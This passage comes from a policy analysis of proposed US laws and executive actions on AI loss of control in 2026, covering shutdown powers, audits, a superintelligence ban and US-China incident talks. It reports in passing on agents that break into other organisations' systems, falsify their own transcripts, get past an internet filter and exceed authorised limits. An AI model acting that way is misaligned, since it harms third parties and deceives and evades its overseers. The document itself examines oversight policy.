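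Lieu argues that the urgent problem is "closed-weight" models, which he said in August were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In the attacks OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer, the agents ran code on other organisations' machines, but there is no public evidence that any of them copied its own weights there. Switching off the models would have stopped them from making new decisions, but it would not have removed programs already running elsewhere, such as the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published.

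The objection holds for models whose weights anyone can download. No American order can recall those copies, and the bill only directs CISA to consider how companies make weights available when it decides whom to cover. The FRONTIER Act goes somewhat further, applying its orders to modified versions of a model and to later models trained substantially on that model's output. But those orders bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so an unconnected person abroad could keep using a copy. Developers therefore need to protect their weights from theft as well as maintain an off switch.

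### Who should decide to use it

A government that can switch off a company's product can threaten to do so for reasons other than safety. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests this could happen in practice.

The wording of the Kill Switch Act gives officials broad discretion. Almost any malfunction could look like a model pursuing an unintended goal. The bill would also require companies to be able to suspend any account that DHS identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the company's own terms of service, and DHS could order such suspensions after an incident. A hostile official might try to use this power against a newspaper or a political campaign.

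A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the secretary who issued the order to reconsider, and would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. DHS would have to report to Congress on the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. It also sets no expiration date for orders.

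Lieu replies that the government already restricts models and does it badly. His example is the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which he calls "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so everyone lost access.

He is right that a law with defined steps is better than improvisation. But his bill would leave the export controls and the Pentagon's powers in place, so officials could still use whichever was most convenient. A new power reduces the danger of abuse only if it replaces some of the old ones or at least comes with tighter limits.

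The AI Emergency Button Act, sponsored by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require advanced models sold in the United States to have an emergency shutdown mechanism, but would let each model's developer decide when to use it. In September, Kennedy sought unanimous consent for the bill, a procedure that skips the usual debate but fails if any senator objects. Mark (2026), in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill*, cites an Anadolu Agency report that the request failed, but does not name the senator who objected. The Senate did not vote on the bill itself when the request failed.

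Kennedy worries about models that improve themselves beyond effective human control. His approach gives the decision to the people who know the model best and can act fastest. But they would also lose the revenue, and might hesitate when most of the harm fell on others. A federal power to step in seems justified for that case, if it expires quickly and a court can review it.

### The FRONTIER Act

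Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, started with a much larger proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which they released in June as a 269-page discussion draft. It had sections on frontier models, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for that idea. The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Lieu co-chairs, came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

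The bill they introduced in July concentrates on frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds duties as a developer gets bigger:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Safety report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
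| Large | Over three years, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Published safety plan; yearly outside audit; summaries, normally every three months, of risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Continuing review by a federally licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

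The yearly audit would check whether a company had followed its own plan, while the verifier would judge whether the plan was good enough. For example, if a company promised that staff would read 1% of its agents' transcripts, the auditor would check that they had done so, and the verifier would judge whether reading 1% could catch an attack like the one in July.

The verifier judges a model by whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster would have an expected loss of $10 billion, so $11 billion of expected benefits might justify it. The bill does not require the people who face the risk to receive any of the benefits. Adding an upper limit on the risk, whatever the benefits, would be safer.

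Verifiers would also work for the companies they judge. The bill requires them to be independent of the AI industry, and the Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if it approved a model whose safeguards proved inadequate. But people harmed by such a model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This limit on liability might persuade more firms to become verifiers, but it also makes the department's willingness to revoke licences much more important.

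The bill's incident rules are better suited to the events of 2026 than California's or the Kill Switch Act's. A developer would have to report loss of control of a frontier model even if nobody was hurt and only its own staff were using the model. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack by about 22 July. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so the Commerce Department would have to explain which smaller events count.

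The department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with half the computing, the bill would not cover it and officials could not add it.

### Emergency orders and state law

The FRONTIER Act's shutdown power would be harder to use than the Kill Switch Act's, but it would cover more of a company's activities. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or internal use of a model as well as its sale, but only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face attack would probably have led to a report but not a suspension order.

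The secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, at which the secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on current facts. Courts could review a final order, but could review a provisional order only on constitutional claims. Losing 45 days could hurt a company, but these limits protect it better than an order with no end date would.

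The bill also addresses the weakness in Lieu's reply. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make another improvised response like the one in June harder to defend in court. Officials could still cite a different reason for a restriction, as the Pentagon did when it called Anthropic a supply chain risk.

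Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, supports it partly because it would set uniform national standards, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Under the bill, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still regulate organisations that use AI, and their own agencies' use of it.

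The word "new" leaves it unclear whether California's SB 53, already in force, would survive. If it did not, there could be a gap in incident reporting, because the bill does not delay preemption but gives the Commerce Department 180 days to create a federal channel for reports. Congress could close the gap by keeping state duties in force until that channel opens.

### Trahan's November revision

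On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She had not released the new text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast. The change would bring her closer to Lieu, who told Bloomberg Government that he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

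Her revision would also expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

The original bill would make developers assess the dangers of using models internally, but it would not specifically require them to report how much of their research those models do. The public now depends on self-reported figures such as Anthropic's 26%. An auditor could ask who chose each experiment behind such a figure, who checked the result, and whether anyone on staff could explain the change that followed.

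Companies could object that there is no agreed way to count tasks led by AI. One company might count a task if a model wrote the plan, while another might count it only if no person changed the plan. Their numbers would not be comparable, and publishing details could help competitors. These are reasons to standardise the definitions and keep the details confidential. Without a disclosure duty, measurement would still be imperfect, and each company could choose whether to publish anything.

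### Banning superintelligence

A bill from Sanders and Casar would ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, defines this as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government.

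The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to deceive people, modify the system's own functions, or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

Existing models may already meet parts of this definition. The bill covers AI that merely matches people, but doesn't say whether that means an average adult or a leading expert. A model that passes law and medical exams and also writes software arguably qualifies. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their own transcripts in July, so they seem able to deceive. Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar* quotes an interview in which Casar used a different test, describing AI that "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". A highly capable system that people could reliably switch off would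 be legal under that test but illegal under the summary's.

Defenders can reply that Congress often sets a broad standard and leaves the details to an agency. A Department of Artificial Intelligence could publish tests and update them, much as regulators decide which new chemicals are dangerous.

That works for licensing but less well for crimes. According to The Daily Wire's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With Corporate Death Penalty*, the sponsors propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, and compare these to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, and an engineer may not know what a model can do until after training it. Prison terms would be easier to defend if they applied only to people who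 knowingly broke a published limit or ignored an order to stop.

### The pause and China

Developers would also have to pause work on other advanced AI until the department was running and had written safety rules. They would then have to submit a plan before developing a model and get approval before releasing it. Casar said the pause would not stop all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

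The pause reportedly begins at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25, twice the pause's threshold. At the prices assumed earlier, reaching that threshold would cost about $14 million in computing. The pause would therefore affect many companies that are far from building superintelligence, including some that the benefits office might want to buy from. A threshold of 10^26 would exempt many of them, though it could miss smaller models that are unusually capable.

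The most serious objection is that China might not pause. Suppose American companies are seven months ahead and the department takes eighteen months to write its rules. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, they would catch up after seven months and be eleven months ahead by the end. The rules may take longer than eighteen months, given how late OMB was with M-24-10.

Sanders's bill would direct the government to pursue an international ban. He said it would be irresponsible to let companies make their products more advanced while their leaders admit they are losing control, and he urged President Trump to seek limits with President Xi Jinping. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins the race to superintelligence "wins", but the country that builds it may gain very little if nobody can control it.

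That reply is persuasive for a system that nobody can control, but it doesn't justify an open-ended pause on models that people can control. If Chinese companies overtook American ones in such models, they would gain real commercial and military advantages. They might slow down somewhat without American models to learn from, but Congress shouldn't count on that. A pause would be easier to defend if it had an end date, or if it took effect when China accepted a similar limit that inspectors could check. Steinhauser, who supports the Kill Switch Act, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

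### What the bills leave to employers

None of the three bills deals directly with passive loss of control in ordinary workplaces. The Kill Switch Act defines loss of control by what a system does, and the FRONTIER Act covers catastrophe. A clerk who approves eighty drafts without opening the attachments would not violate either bill. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would slow the arrival of new models, but the clerk's office could keep using its existing tool.

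Trahan's revision comes closest to addressing the loss of human understanding, because researchers who hand more of their work to AI may understand less of the system they are building. Audits of recursive self-improvement could reveal this loss within AI companies, but not among their customers.

The Kill Switch Act's provision on backup systems could have an indirect effect. If DHS ordered a vendor to shut down the model behind the benefits tool, the office would need an earlier version of the model or people who could decide cases by hand. The bill would have CISA consider requiring developers to plan for that change, but it would not require the office to keep anyone who could do the work. An office that had let those people go would have a strong reason to ask DHS not to issue the order, which could make officials slower to use their new power.

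### The elections and the time left

More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate in November, according to Lau and colleagues. This suggests that many voters want Congress to act, though not necessarily on loss of control, since someone worried about a data centre's effect on their electricity bill could have given the same answer as someone worried about rogue agents. Opposition to data centres also crosses party lines. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both oppose them, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

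Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. From January they can set the agenda and demand documents from AI companies. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they will need votes from at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need at least 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

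House Democrats have not agreed on who will lead their work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a select committee, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority.

In November, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Moran chairs it with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened and advise Congress. This could have helped in July, when early public accounts were incomplete. But a caucus is an informal group with no power to demand records, so its members would depend on companies' cooperation or on a committee with subpoena power.

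Bills that Congress has not passed expire when the new Congress begins on 3 January, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before then. He calls it "a common sense idea" that can get through in that time.

He has little time to pass the bill, because Republicans control the House schedule until January and it was still in committee in late November. In the Senate, the quickest route is unanimous consent, which Kennedy could not get for a bill that left the decision with companies. A bill that gives the decision to DHS seems likely to draw at least one objection too.

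The annual defence bill is a more realistic route for some AI provisions, because Congress passes one almost every year. It may include the language on human responsibility for weapons and the AI incident reporting programme under consideration in the two chambers. Lawmakers are also trying to add limits on AI chip sales to China, with support from House leaders of both parties. Lieu could ask negotiators to add his bill too, but it covers civilian companies and would give new powers to a different department, so they could easily leave it for January.

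## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

By September 2026, the heads of several AI companies were asking for slower development, and President Trump was telling them not to slow down. At the end of that month, he and six executives signed a one-page accord under which the companies would police themselves. Five days later he announced a task force, which is due to advise him by about 1 February 2027 on what role the government should play.

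### The companies ask to slow down

Employees had raised the subject in July in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Riley (2026) in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*, he argued that new models need more time for proper evaluation. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of AI development, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei.

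The companies could not easily take the second step by themselves. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together may break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. A statute could solve both problems.

By then OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some of their work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.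 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Sceptics suspect that leading companies ask for rules in order to protect their lead. The Super Intelligence Force's charter reflects this worry by warning against "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. A team of resident evaluators costing $20 million a year would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but 40% of the revenue of one earning $50 million. This disparity is a good reason to make the duties grow with the company, as the FRONTIER Act would. It does not show that the companies invented the danger, and OpenAI gave up sales when it shelved a finished model. But each company decided for itself when to stop and will decide when to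 resume.

Trump rejected the idea within days. According to Axios, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that he also asked American companies not to slow down, so that the United States would keep its dominance over China.

### Four layers of control

The companies' promises appear at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company that signed the accord on 29 September agreed to have:

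1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it pursues the right goals) during training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
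4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology changes.

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Huang has since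 left Nvidia, and nobody can use the accord to hold his successor to its terms.

The second layer could have helped in July, because a team responsible for finding gaps in OpenAI's monitoring might have noticed that the monitoring did not cover the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The fourth layer looks less useful by itself, since OpenAI's board had already set up a safety committee in 2024, two years before the attack.

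The third layer depends on who the auditor is and what it checks. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that examined different things. Publicly traded companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but federal law requires those audits, and a regulator inspects the auditors.

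Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has kept its promises, because the four promises have no deadlines and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. A signatory could settle the question by naming its auditor and publishing what the auditor examined and what the company fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises about resident evaluators more than two weeks before the accord, so those promises do not count as results of it.

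If the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treated a broken promise as deception, proving that a company had hired no outside auditor would be much easier than proving that its controls were not "robust".

In the accord's favor, six companies, most of them direct competitors, accepted the same list while Congress had passed nothing. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step. It meets part of Amodei's first request, although an auditor who visits a company may see less than an evaluator who works there. It doesn't meet his second request, because none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI.

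### What the Force can do

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), Executive Order 14434 called for a proposed federal definition within 60 days, by 28 November. The definition could matter for legislation because the administration's term covers the benefits office's drafting tool, while Sanders and Casar use almost the same word for the systems they want to ban.

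Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its three vice chairs are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Office of Personnel Management director Scott Kupor. Vice President JD Vance is also a member, according to Riley, as are Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Sacks, Trump's previous AI adviser, will advise from outside government.

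The Force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, among others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Under its charter, it must plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" while preventing overregulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the sectors the Force will examine, including finance, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, along with threats to biosecurity and the water supply. The Force's report to Trump, due 120 days after the announcement, should cover the risks of AI, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

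Press accounts describe a body that coordinates and recommends, with no new power over companies, and they mention no budget. But several members have powers of their own. Ferguson's commission can sue companies, and Michael's department is a large customer of theirs. Kupor's office sets personnel policy for much of the civil service, so he could do more than anyone else on the Force to help reviewers like the clerk with eighty files. He could, for example, require agencies to train reviewers and keep them in practice, though the reported charter doesn't call for this.

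Under its charter, the Force will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. If it recommends such a requirement, it will add a Republican administration's support to what several bills in Congress already propose. If it recommends against one, federal officials will continue to depend on what companies choose to tell them.

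Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to risk management at the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair. The Federal Reserve assigns dedicated teams of examiners to the largest banks. This is close to Amodei's first step, except that a bank cannot refuse the examiners.

Representative Lori Trahan objected that the Force had no durable strategy backed by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. Senator Mark Warner had been ambivalent about Trump's earlier reliance on voluntary measures. Fortune (2026) reported that he welcomed the June order on model testing, but in his own statement he called it a rehash of Biden's policy and earlier bills. The Democrats' complaint is fair, since a president can dissolve a task force as easily as create one. The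 Force could still give Congress useful evidence if the White House publishes its report.

### Criminals and malfunctions

Suppose a thief uses an AI model to break into the benefits office and redirect payments to his own account. Now suppose instead that the office's own AI agent changes the account numbers while working through a backlog. The applicants lose the same money in both cases, but a prosecutor can charge only the thief.

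In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution similarly distinguishes deliberate attacks using AI from accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research. The administration's new bodies deal mainly with deliberate attacks. On 5 November the Justice Department launched its own Super Intelligence Task Force, led by Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it targets foreign states and those they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. Attorney General Todd Blanche said it would help keep "bad actors at home or abroad" from manipulating the technology.

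The Force's responsibilities are less clear. The term "SI-enabled threats" suggests people using AI as a tool. But Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says the group will also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and "other system failures". The last category could include an agent that attacks someone without being instructed to.

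| Case | Justice Department task force | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| A fraud ring uses AI to redirect benefit payments | Within its purpose | Within its purpose |
| A foreign government manipulates an American model | Within its purpose | Within its purpose |
| A company's agents break into another organisation without instructions | Outside its purpose, unless someone committed fraud | Will review how the government learns of such incidents |
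| A clerk approves wrong drafts without reading the files | Outside its purpose | Absent from the reported charter |

The third case happened repeatedly in 2026. The Justice Department could become involved if a company lied to customers or investors about its safeguards.

### The risk of not being first

Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind increases the dangers from America's adversaries and being first makes them easier to address. He told CNBC that no American should think a coordinated slowdown is "a good strategy".

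The argument for this is serious, because American safeguards do not apply to a model built in China, and a country with better models can find and fix flaws in its own software before an enemy exploits them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent saying that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

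Bessent overstated his case when he told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from foreign models, which he described as mostly Chinese (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports describe American models breaking into other organisations' systems that summer, attacks that the American lead in AI did not prevent.

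The effect of slowing down on the American lead also depends on how companies do it. Suppose American companies are ten months ahead, and each new model waits a month for outside tests while its developer trains the next one. Every release comes a month later, so the lead falls to nine months and stays there. If the companies instead stop all development for a month four times a year, and China never stops, they lose four months of their lead every year and all of it in two and a half years. Clayton's objection is therefore much stronger against repeated pauses in development than against a fixed period of testing. Trump's order in June had already invited companies to accept up to 30 days of testing.

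Trump and Bessent both say that the United States is clearly ahead. A larger lead would let the country take more time for testing without falling behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes the administration's caution easier to understand.

By November, Trump sounded more open to rules. After meeting President Xi Jinping on 19 November, he said he would accept "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Three days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He wanted researchers to leave the "default path", but the accord, which Meta had signed, lets companies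 stay on it.

### Talking to China

In September the US and Chinese governments discussed AI for the first time as part of their trade talks, according to China's Commerce Ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the White House announced a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. China confirmed both, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Each side expected the next exchange in November.

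It is unclear whether that exchange took place as a separate meeting. In a speech reported on 11 November, Bessent said that the dialogue had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, paraphrased him as saying that the two countries "are establishing" the incident channel. He also expected them to share methods for testing models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised greater cooperation on it, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

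Bessent described one new understanding from Shenzhen, that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. This goes beyond the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included it, and Bessent also gave a narrower version, that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. A commander could satisfy that version by launching drones that then choose their own targets. In September Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, and nothing Bessent described would obviously prevent that.

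The incident channel may prove more useful. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* paraphrases Bessent as saying that the talks could cover "uncontrollable autonomous AI agents" and the spread of weapons capabilities to terrorists and other non-state groups. Talks about such agents would address misbehaving systems more directly than the Justice Department's task force does. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely reason to use the channel would be an agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

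If an American company's agent shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation, but only if Washington knew what had happened. Triolo said that both governments would need to require their companies to report serious incidents before they could agree on when to warn each other. The United States still has no such federal requirement, and Australia heard about the OpenAI agent in its Medicare portal only after 84 days.
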